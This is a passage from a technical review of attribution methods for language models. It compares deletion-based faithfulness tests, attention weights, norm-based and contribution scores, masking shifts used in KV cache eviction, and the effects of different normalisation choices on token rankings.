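The correct ranking for model A removes $x_4$ first, then $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$. After each removal, the output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives an average of 0.75. Model B depends mostly on one input, so its correct ranking scores 0.90. Even a wrong ranking for B, which removes $x_4$ before $x_3$, scores 0.775, higher than the correct ranking for A. Interactions between inputs also affect the score. Model C's output falls only when both inputs of a pair have been removed, while model D's falls as soon as one has, so the worst ranking for D scores higher than the best ranking for C.

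Edin and colleagues correct for this by locating each score between the limits for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

The perfect ranking for A now scores 1 and the flawed ranking for B about 0.77. Finding the exact limits requires trying every possible order of removal, which is feasible only for texts of about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues build the order step by step, keeping only the most promising candidates. Five candidates were enough on most datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000.

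The tests covered twelve small language models, all versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The correction often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness, Kendall's τ between the model rankings before and after correction was 0.71 to 0.93 on four datasets but only 0.25 on the news articles, where just over 60% of model pairs kept their order. For sufficiency, τ ranged from 0.43 to 1.0. Rankings of attribution methods within one model changed less, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99, except on one dataset where the sufficiency ranking of methods changed but that of models did not. The correction cannot reorder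 the methods on a single text, because they all share the same two limits, so it can change their average ranking only by changing how much each text counts. Raw scores are therefore reasonably safe for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had used raw scores to compare models.

### Unusual inputs and the choice of replacement

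In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) refined the objection that a probability may drop after deletion only because the damaged text is unusual. For a given trained model, replacing the tokens does cause the drop, but its size partly reflects factors that nobody wants in an explanation. Hase et al. give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, an analyst replaces the word with BERT's mask token, which never appeared in that training. The model's output for the mask token, and therefore the explanation, depends largely on the model's random starting point and training settings.

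Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from texts in five ways and measured how accurately BERT and RoBERTa classified the altered inputs. Blocking attention to the removed tokens and substituting the mask token lowered accuracy the least. Setting the embeddings to zero, cutting the tokens out, or averaging over plausible substitutes usually lowered it more. With BERT on film-review sentences, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Hase and colleagues treat high accuracy as a sign that the input is still normal for the model, but it could also mean that the replacement removed less information.

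Their remedy is to train the model on texts with missing tokens. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 23 points and almost erased the differences between replacements, while lowering accuracy on ordinary texts by less than one point. The comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues take this drop as evidence that unusual inputs had inflated the scores. But they compared raw scores across differently trained models, and their paper is one of the eleven that Edin and colleagues list. The remedy is also impractical for explaining a large model that somebody else has already trained.

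The choice of replacement can determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that their order under the deletion test changed substantially with the replacement. They also proved that, for linear models, the gradient multiplied by the input is an optimal ranking if the test sets inputs to zero, but the plain gradient is optimal if the test adds random noise. In the earlier example of a model that computes $5x_1 + x_2$, setting inputs to zero puts $x_2$ first because it contributed more to the output. Adding noise that averages 0.5 puts $x_1$ first because the noise changes the output by an average of 2.5 through $x_1$ and 0.5 through $x_2$.

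A language-model test can favor a method in the same way. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues propose, divides up the change in log-probability when end-of-sequence markers replace the prompt tokens. The deletion test uses the same marker. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, but some of that lead may come from the shared marker.

Insertion gave more stable rankings in the experiments of Picard and colleagues, but the stability came from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from heavily altered images, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical replacements. This makes the comparison fairer, but which method scores best may still depend on the replacement chosen.

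### Controlling how much of the text remains

Some newer tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion. Zhao and Shan's 2024 test uses an attribution score between 0 and 1 as the probability of keeping a token's embedding, and sets the other embeddings to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this test rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores came second of eight on the sufficiency version of the test, with 0.132, and most real methods scored below 0.09.

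Huang and Chan raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 keep 40% of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8 and 0.4 and keep 60%. The order stays the same, but the first score is now twice the second instead of four times, so the test no longer measures the original magnitudes.

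The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, with 15 random draws at each tested value of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. The measure for each draw was how far the model's whole next-token distribution moved. In the main experiments the model recomputed its attention weights on the damaged text, and in a second version it reused the original weights.

With the correction, random scores came last on average in the sufficiency version on both models. But most methods beat them only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong tokens highest.

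In the version of the test that removes high-scoring tokens, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one of them. This is partly due to another normalization, which divides each effect by the effect of zeroing the whole input and can give values above 1. On that model, scores ranged from 1.6 to 2.4 for yes/no questions about passages and from 0.3 to 0.8 on the other four datasets, so one dataset dominated the average. Without that dataset, random scores would beat only one method, and Grad-ELLM would drop from first to fourth. Huang and Chan also used the same test to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset.

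### Interventions, human evidence and other methods

Researchers often call a ranking faithful when it agrees with the effects of interventions, with the tokens that people marked as evidence, or with another attribution method. A method can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

Deletion tests are interventions that can show the output depends on certain tokens under a certain replacement, but not how the model combined those tokens in the original run. Different interventions can also disagree. Grad-ELLM, for example, came first in Huang and Chan's corrected removal test but seventh of nine, counting random scores, in their insertion test. A method can also get a good score by searching for it directly. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of tokens and kept the one with the best sufficiency. This search beat LIME, the best conventional method they tested, in nine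 of ten comparisons.

Agreement with human-marked evidence measures a ranking's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that correctly highlights the road would score lower because the road is outside the car. In DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, attention weights agreed with human-marked evidence better than gradients and LIME did on five of seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven. Liang and colleagues found a similar split in a current language model. On 48 questions that require combining facts, a method called AttnLRP recovered all the supporting facts most often, in 87.5% of cases, but had the worst RISE score of seven methods.

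The marked evidence sometimes comes from language models rather than people. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used two OpenAI models to label the evidence and kept the tokens that both selected. Agreement with such labels shows that a method matches those models' interpretation of the text.

Planting a sentence in the prompt is a stronger check when the sentence contains an answer the model could not have known, such as a random number. If the model gets the number right, it must have used the planted sentence, and a ranking that misses the sentence is wrong. But recall of the planted sentence doesn't measure whether the ranking finds other words the model needed, such as those in the question. A method that succeeds on simple retrieval may also fail on tasks where nobody knows in advance which tokens matter.

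Agreement between two attribution methods is useful when one approximates the other with less computation. Otherwise, it may only mean that both make the same mistake. Similarly, the disagreement between attention and gradients did not show which was wrong. Edin and colleagues note that some critics extend this objection to deletion tests. Removing tokens and recording the effect is itself an attribution method, so a good deletion score may show only that the method being tested is similar to deletion.

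## Attention weights, value norms and projections compared

The 2019 experiments left out the vectors that an attention head multiplies by its weights. Norm-based scores account for the length of those vectors, and contribution weights also account for their direction.

### Weight times length

Attention weights are never negative, so the length of a weighted vector is the weight times the length of the vector:

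$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert$$

If all the projected value vectors in a row were equally long, norm-based scores would rank the tokens exactly as raw attention weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this was roughly true of BERT by running the 12-layer version, with 12 heads per layer, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence had a start marker and two consecutive paragraphs, each followed by a separator marker, and was at most 128 tokens long.

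The lengths of the transformed vectors varied by about 22% around their mean in an average head, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation came from the learned matrices. The lengths of the hidden vectors entering the heads varied by only 12%, but in the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, $W_V W_O$ stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

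The variation was also systematic. For the separator, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to multiply that weight by the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the marker at the start, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation. Norm-based scores showed that these tokens added little to the output. (The paper's appendix describes the correlation as one between the weight and the *weighted* length. That is probably a slip, because a weighted length normally rises with the weight, and the correlation for ordinary words would then not be close to zero.)

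Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 is the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. Without the markers, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights cannot show.

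Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found that some tokens in GPT-2 received little attention but had very long value vectors. A token with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice what a token with all of the attention would add if its value vector had length 1.

### Word alignments from weights and norms

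Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two scores on word alignment, using Transformers they had trained to translate German into English. At each step, the model takes the English word it has just produced as input and predicts the next one, so a row of the matrix could correspond to either word, and they tested both. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

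| Model | Row matched to | Attention weights | Norm-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads per layer | Word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 heads per layer | Word predicted next | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 8 heads per layer | Word just read | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| 8 heads per layer | Word predicted next | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Norm-based scores had a lower error rate in every row. The best norm-based error rate fell between those of two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). Much of the improvement came from the marker at the end of the German sentence, which received heavy attention but had a short vector.

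The comparison changes two things at once, however. To get one weight-based score per layer, Kobayashi and colleagues added up the heads' attention weights. For the norm-based score, they added the heads' weighted vectors and measured the length of the sum, which lets opposing vectors cancel. Picking the best layer also requires links marked by people, and agreement with those links measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the 4-head model, the layer with the largest average norm-based score was the best one for the word just read, but for the predicted word the same rule chose a layer with an error rate of 83.0.

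### Two meanings of value-weighted attention

Cunningham and Cirone call the norm-based score, which measures the vector after the output matrix $W_O$ is applied, "value-weighted attention". Other researchers multiply the attention weight by the length of $v_j$, the value vector before $W_O$ is applied. Bricken and Pehlevan did this for GPT-2, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) did it for models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

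Ranking tokens by the length of their weighted value vectors can give different results before and after the output matrix is applied. Suppose two tokens have equal attention weights and value vectors (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the output matrix halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The first token's vector is longer before the matrix is applied (3 against 2) but shorter afterward (1.5 against 4). Only the measurement after the matrix describes what the head adds to the residual stream.

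Mudarisov and colleagues found that within a head, the value vectors of all tokens except the first had nearly the same length, so multiplying by that length can do little to reorder those tokens. This seems to conflict with the results for BERT and GPT-2, but their study used newer models, excluded the first token and measured the vectors before the output matrix. Their result suggests that in these models, the version that uses $v_j$ differs from raw attention mainly in how it treats the first token, which often gets a lot of attention but has a short vector.

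### Adding direction

The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight splits into three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i, \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output, and their alignment. The alignment is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is perpendicular and −1 if it points the opposite way. The weighted vectors add up to the output, which is why a row of contribution weights sums to one:

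$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\big\langle o_i, \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\big\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \frac{\langle o_i,o_i\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = 1$$

An invented head that attends to four tokens shows how far the three scores can diverge.

| Token | Weight | Projected value | Weighted vector | Norm-based score | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.12 |
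| B | 0.2 | (0, 4.5) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | (7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.2 | (0, −4) | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | −0.12 |

The weighted vectors add up to the output, (0.8, 0.1), whose squared length is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. For token C, the weighted vector's inner product with the output is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.56, so C's share is 0.56/0.65, or about 0.86. The same steps give 0.08/0.65 for A, 0.09/0.65 for B and −0.08/0.65 for D, and the four shares sum to one.

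Each score ranks a different token first. A has the largest weight but a very short vector. B adds the longest vector, but D cancels most of it, leaving only 0.1 in the second coordinate. C has the smallest weight but supplies most of what remains.

A token with a low contribution weight can still change the head's output substantially. If B had added nothing, the output would have been (0.8, −0.8), which points about 52 degrees away from the original. B's contribution weight is only 0.14 because most of its vector is perpendicular to the final output, and a projection leaves out the perpendicular part.

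### Deletion tests on four models

Cunningham and Cirone ran deletion tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B to compare four scores: the attention weight, the norm-based score, the norm-based score divided by the length of the attention block's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight to that output. They averaged each score down its column, set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The texts were math word problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

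Contribution weights were best at finding both tokens whose removal did a lot of damage and tokens the model could do without. The divided norm-based score came second, slightly ahead of the undivided one, and raw attention came last. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length did. The main exception was DeepSeek-7B on web text, where attention did not follow this ranking at first when the highest-scoring tokens were removed. On multiple-choice and other question tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also let the researchers remove more low-scoring tokens before accuracy fell.

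These results exclude tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector of the start-of-text marker. Cunningham and Cirone protected such tokens from removal because removing them does disproportionate damage even though they carry little meaning. In the appendix, they repeated the test without this protection. Removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline.

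Cunningham and Cirone treat the collapse as evidence against attention, because attention had ranked tokens without content as the most important. But by their own measure, a ranking is better when removing its top tokens does more damage, so the collapse counts in favor of attention. Qwen3-8B has several such tokens without content, and most of the scores ranked some of them near the bottom, so the model also got worse early when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed. The published order of the four scores therefore applies only to tokens with content, not to all the tokens that a model needs.

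### Does the test favor projections?

The tests measure perplexity, which depends on everything the model computes after the attention block. Contribution weights could therefore have done poorly, so their success is not circular. But some features of the test design favor them.

One is that the tests remove many tokens at once. If a set $S$ of tokens is zeroed in one head while the attention weights stay fixed, the share of the original output that remains along its own direction is

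$$1 - \sum_{j\in S} c_{ij}$$

Unlike lengths, contribution weights thus add up correctly over a group of tokens. In the four-token example, B and D have the highest norm-based scores, but zeroing both moves the output by only 0.1 because they nearly cancel each other. C and B have the highest contribution weights, and zeroing both moves the output by 1.14. If the test instead removed one token at a time and measured how far the head's output moved, norm-based scores would be exactly right by definition.

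Cunningham and Cirone also set one removal threshold per layer, so their tests compare tokens across heads. Attention weights sum to one even in a head that adds almost nothing to the layer, whereas weights based on contribution to the block's output are smaller in such a head. Part of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from differences between heads rather than from better rankings within each head.

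Taking absolute values lets a token that strongly opposes the output count as important, but the scores then no longer sum to one. In the example, A and D tie at 0.12, although one slightly supports the output and the other opposes it.

### How much each factor explains

In a separate analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone examined which of the three factors accounts for the differences between contribution weights. For each combination of factors, they fitted the contribution weight as a constant times the product of those factors. The table gives the share of variance each fit explained on web text.

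| Factors | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens after the first, attention alone explains less than half of the variance. Adding length raises the explained share to 0.579, and adding alignment raises it to 0.834. The results for math problems are similar, at 0.455, 0.587 and 0.863. The small gain from length fits Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that value vectors after the first have similar lengths, although they measured those vectors before the output matrix was applied.

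The regression cannot show which factors matter to the model's predictions, because the score it predicts is computed from those same factors. All three together would explain 100% of the variance by definition. The relative importance of the factors also depends on which tokens are included. Over all tokens, adding length to the attention weight explains more of the variance than adding alignment, but the opposite is true when the first token is excluded.

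### Zeroing a value and masking a token

The deletion tests set a token's vector to zero but keep that layer's attention weights. An analyst can also mask the token before the softmax, so that the head cannot attend to it. The softmax then redistributes the token's weight among the other tokens.

In the example, zeroing A's value removes (0.1, 0) from the output, a change of 0.1. Masking A instead doubles the remaining weights, to 0.4 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D. The output becomes (1.4, 0.2), about 0.61 away from the original (0.8, 0.1). Masking therefore moves the output about six times as far as zeroing, although A's vector is almost zero.

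The general formula takes two steps. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove that masking token $j$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-\alpha_{ij})$, because the softmax denominator loses the share that belonged to token $j$. The new output is what remains after zeroing, scaled up by that factor:

$$o_i' = \frac{o_i - \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{1-\alpha_{ij}}$$

Subtracting the original output gives the shift:

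$$o_i' - o_i = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(o_i-\tilde v_j)}{1-\alpha_{ij}}$$

The formula is exact for one head with fixed queries, keys and values. *PeekKV* (2026) gives the same result and notes that the weight must be below one, which is true for every earlier token because the current token always gets some attention. The shift depends on the distance between the token's vector and the output, while the effect of zeroing depends on the vector's norm.

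| Token | Shift when zeroed | Shift when masked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.80 | 1.04 |

Zeroing and masking both rank the tokens B, D, C, A, but they can also give opposite rankings. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value 0 and 0.1 to a token with value 10, so its output is 1. Zeroing the first token changes nothing, while zeroing the second moves the output by 1, so the second token ranks higher. Masking the first token raises the output to 10, a shift of 9, while masking the second lowers it to 0, a shift of 1, so the first token ranks higher.

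### Evidence from cache eviction

Research on saving memory has tested the masking formula at large scale. While a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Eviction methods delete some of these entries. *MomentKV* (2026) explains that these methods score tokens differently but all renormalize attention over the remaining entries, which makes eviction a form of masking rather than zeroing.

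*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) ranks cache entries by the masking formula, using value vectors before the output matrix. It squares the shifts and sums them over the last eight queries of the prompt. SnapKV, an older method, ranks entries by attention weights from a similar window. The table gives average scores on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, with 128,000-token texts and 5% of the cache kept.

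| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.84 | 87.01 | 89.02 |
| SnapKV (attention weights) | 79.57 | 76.68 | 77.72 |
| CriticalKV (weights and values) | 78.72 | 77.43 | 78.06 |
| DropKV (masking formula) | 82.00 | 83.77 | 85.40 |

The masking formula recovered much of the loss from using attention weights alone. On one retrieval task with Mistral-7B, DropKV scored 92.2 and SnapKV scored 47.8. The advantage was smaller on LongBench, a set of more varied tasks, where DropKV beat the best competing method by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Goel and colleagues also added the masking formula to three attention-based eviction methods and improved all three.

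Attention weights still do fairly well in these tests because masking a token whose weight is close to zero barely changes the output, unless the token's vector is very long. *CriticalKV* (2025) proves that selecting entries by attention weight alone, after a first round of selection, minimizes a loose upper bound on the change in output. A small weight is therefore better evidence that a head did not need a token than a large weight is that it did.

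The effects of tokens masked together can cancel, as they can when tokens are zeroed. In the four-token example, masking B alone moves the output by 1.12 and masking D alone moves it by 1.04, but masking both moves it by only 0.54. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best set of tokens to evict is NP-hard, so DropKV scores each token separately. In cases small enough to try every set, DropKV's choice typically moved the output at most 16% further than the best possible set. Those sets were drawn from tokens with little attention, so the result does not show that cancellation is rare among top-ranked tokens.

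Eviction tests measure how well a model performs with a smaller cache. Their results support using the masking formula to predict the effect of eviction, but a token that the model can do without may still have contributed to its original output.

### Which question each score answers

Each score is the exact answer to a question about one head at one position.

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | How far does the output move per unit of change in the token's projected value? |
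| Norm-based score | How far does the output move if the token adds nothing and the other weights stay fixed? |
| Contribution weight | What share of the output, along its own direction, did the token supply? |
| Masking shift | How far does the output move if the head cannot attend to the token? |

The first row follows from the formula for the output, because a small change in $\tilde v_j$ changes the output by $\alpha_{ij}$ times that change. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with using a gradient without multiplying it by the input.

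The last two questions have different answers when tokens are redundant. If a head attends to three tokens with identical value vectors, masking any one of them leaves the output unchanged, because its weight shifts to the other two, which supply the same vector. The masking shift is zero for all three, but their contribution weights equal their attention weights and sum to one. The contribution weights show where the output came from, while the masking shift shows whether it depended on a particular token.

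None of the four scores measures whether the rest of the model used the head's output. Contribution weights measure how much each token adds along the direction of that output, but later layers may depend mostly on another direction. In the four-token example, C ranks first because the output points mainly along the first coordinate. If only the second coordinate affected the next word, the relevant contributions would be 0.9 for B, −0.8 for D and zero for A and C.

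## What dividing by rows, heads or signs does to a ranking

After picking a score, an analyst also chooses what to divide the entries by, so that each row sums to 1 or two heads share a scale. Some of these divisions cannot change a ranking, while others can reverse it.

### A shared positive divisor keeps the order

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of token j at position i, and let $R_i$ be a positive number that divides every score in the row. For any two tokens j and k,

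$$\frac{s_{ij}}{R_i}-\frac{s_{ik}}{R_i}=\frac{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}{R_i}$$

Because $R_i$ is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the sign of the difference, so the two tokens keep their order. This also holds for negative scores and rankings by absolute value.

Row normalization alone cannot change which token ranks first at a position. If the top token changes, the analyst has either added up rows, heads or layers that had different divisors, or changed the signs of the scores. Softmax and subtracting the row's minimum also preserve the order, although they change the ratios between scores.

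The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. For a given input, $p$ is the same for every token, so multiplying the gradient by the input ranks tokens identically for either quantity. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. With log-probability, it divides the gradient at each step by a different $p$ before averaging, so the rankings for probability and log-probability can differ.

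In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. On average, 29% of the attribution went to tokens the model had generated and 25% to the question. Deleting the generated tokens from the table and dividing by what remains would raise the question's share to about 35% without reordering its tokens. Nguyen also describes keeping the generated tokens at their real values along the whole integration path, which changes the gradients and so can reorder the prompt tokens.

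### Column totals

Suppose an analyst wants to rank two tokens by their influence on two positions.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, raw | 8 | 2 |
| Position 2, raw | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Raw total | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Position 1, normalized | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Position 2, normalized | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Normalized total | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Token 1 has the larger raw total, but token 2 has the larger total after row normalization, even though the order of the tokens within each row stayed the same. Normalization divided the scores at position 1 by 10 and those at position 2 by 1, so a unit of score at position 2 now counts ten times as much as a unit at position 1. Any ratio above 7.5 would have put token 2 ahead.

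The raw column total measures how much a token supplied across all rows, which makes sense if a unit means the same thing in every row. Log-probabilities meet this condition because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the entries in each row sum to the log-probability of one token, the raw column totals sum to the log-probability of the passage, but they would not after row normalization.

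The normalized total measures what share of each position's computation came from a token, with every position counting equally. It works better when attributions are vector lengths, since the next layer rescales the vector at each position anyway. But a position where the layer did almost nothing counts as much as one where it changed the prediction.

Sums and averages can also give different impressions of a single row. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, scored how much each part of a prompt and each earlier reasoning step affected the log-probability of a later step. One of their measures divides the sum of the prompt's absolute scores by the sum for the prompt and all earlier steps, and another uses averages instead. If 5 prompt sentences and 45 reasoning steps all have the same score, the first measure is 0.1 and the second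 is 1. A reader who saw only the first might conclude that the model had nearly stopped using the prompt, although each sentence matters as much as each step. With averages, Wei and colleagues found that reliance on the prompt fell early in the reasoning and usually peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through. The pattern was less clear with sums.

### The advantage of early tokens

Column totals of attention weights are biased toward early tokens, even if no row gives those tokens extra weight. *AhaKV* (2025), a paper on cache eviction, proves that if all entries in a row have the same expected value, the expected total falls from each token to the next. For example, in a four-token text with perfectly even attention, the rows are (1), (½, ½), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so the column totals are about 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25.

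| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average after multiplying each row by its length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging corrects for the number of rows in which a token appears, but not for the larger shares that tokens get in short rows. *Evict3R* (2025), a paper on models that reconstruct scenes from video, argues that both corrections are necessary. Cunningham and Cirone used only the column average in their deletion tests, so their attention scores kept some of the bias from short rows.

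The bias matters because the end of a prompt often contains the user's question. According to *ZipCache* (2024), summed attention ranks the tokens of a final question as unimportant. A compression method that uses this ranking discards those tokens or stores them at very low precision, and the model's performance drops sharply.

### Heads and layers

Each head's attention weights sum to one, so adding them over heads counts every head equally. Joint normalization divides the scores of all heads by one total, which preserves the differences between heads.

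For contribution weights, switching from the head's output to the whole attention block's output changes both the divisor and the direction the formula projects onto. Suppose one head adds (2, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, while the other heads together add (−2, 3). Projecting onto the head's output, (2, 1), ranks A above B, but projecting onto the block's output, (0, 4), ranks B above A.

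| Source | Weighted vector | Share of the head's output, (2, 1) | Share of the block's output, (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Token B | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Other heads | (−2, 3) | | 0.75 |

Token A leads within the head, but the other heads cancel its vector completely, so token B leads when the whole block is the reference. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) combines the two approaches by projecting each token's vector onto the block's output and then normalizing within the head. Here that gives 0 for A and 1 for B, which shows that the direction of projection causes the reversal.

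In Cunningham and Cirone's deletion tests, norm-based scores did slightly better after division by the length of the block's output. They took this as a sign that each head's relative influence on the layer matters. But all heads in a layer share this divisor at any given position, so dividing by it cannot change how they compare there. Since the tests ranked tokens separately in each layer, the gain must have come from giving some positions more weight in the column averages.

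Analysts who rank heads instead of tokens face a similar choice. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) gives formulas for dividing each head's score by the total for its layer or for the whole model. If two heads in one layer score 10 and 9 and two in another score 3 and 1, dividing by the model's total leaves the order unchanged. Dividing by each layer's total gives 0.53, 0.47, 0.75 and 0.25, which puts the head that scored 3 first. That head has the largest share of its layer's total, but its raw score is less than a third of the highest.

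Methods that trace influence through a whole model normalize many times and add up the results, so even a step that preserves order can change the final ranking. *DePass* (2025) compared ways of dividing up activations in the feedforward blocks of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On factual prompts, with the top 10% of tokens removed, comprehensiveness was 80.8 with softmax and 64.8 when the method subtracted the minimum and divided by the sum, although both formulas order the shares identically at a single step. A linear split without normalization scored 59.4. *DePass* calls its softmax rule a heuristic, so its support comes from tests like this one.

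### Rows with negative scores

Contribution weights, gradient-based scores and many matrices from recurrent models contain negative entries. The table applies several common treatments to the row (0.6, −0.5, 0.1), in which token 2 has a strong negative effect on the output.

| Treatment | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Divide by the sum | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 2 |
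| Divide by the sum of absolute values, keep signs | 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Take absolute values, divide by their sum | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Set negatives to zero, divide by the sum | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Softmax | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Take absolute values, rescale from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |

Dividing by the sum preserves signs and ratios, and the results sum to one. But the entries no longer look like shares, because token 1 appears to supply three times the output. Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps the entries between −1 and 1 but breaks conservation, since they now sum to 0.17.

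Taking absolute values moves token 2 from last place to second. This is reasonable for finding tokens that had a strong effect in either direction, but it removes the direction, so a row and its exact opposite become identical. This problem featured in a 2018 dispute about image classifiers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the finding came from ignoring signs and from counting pixels whose scores were zero because of the chosen baseline. When they corrected both, integrated gradients for the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. Adebayo and colleagues say their later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addresses these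 objections.

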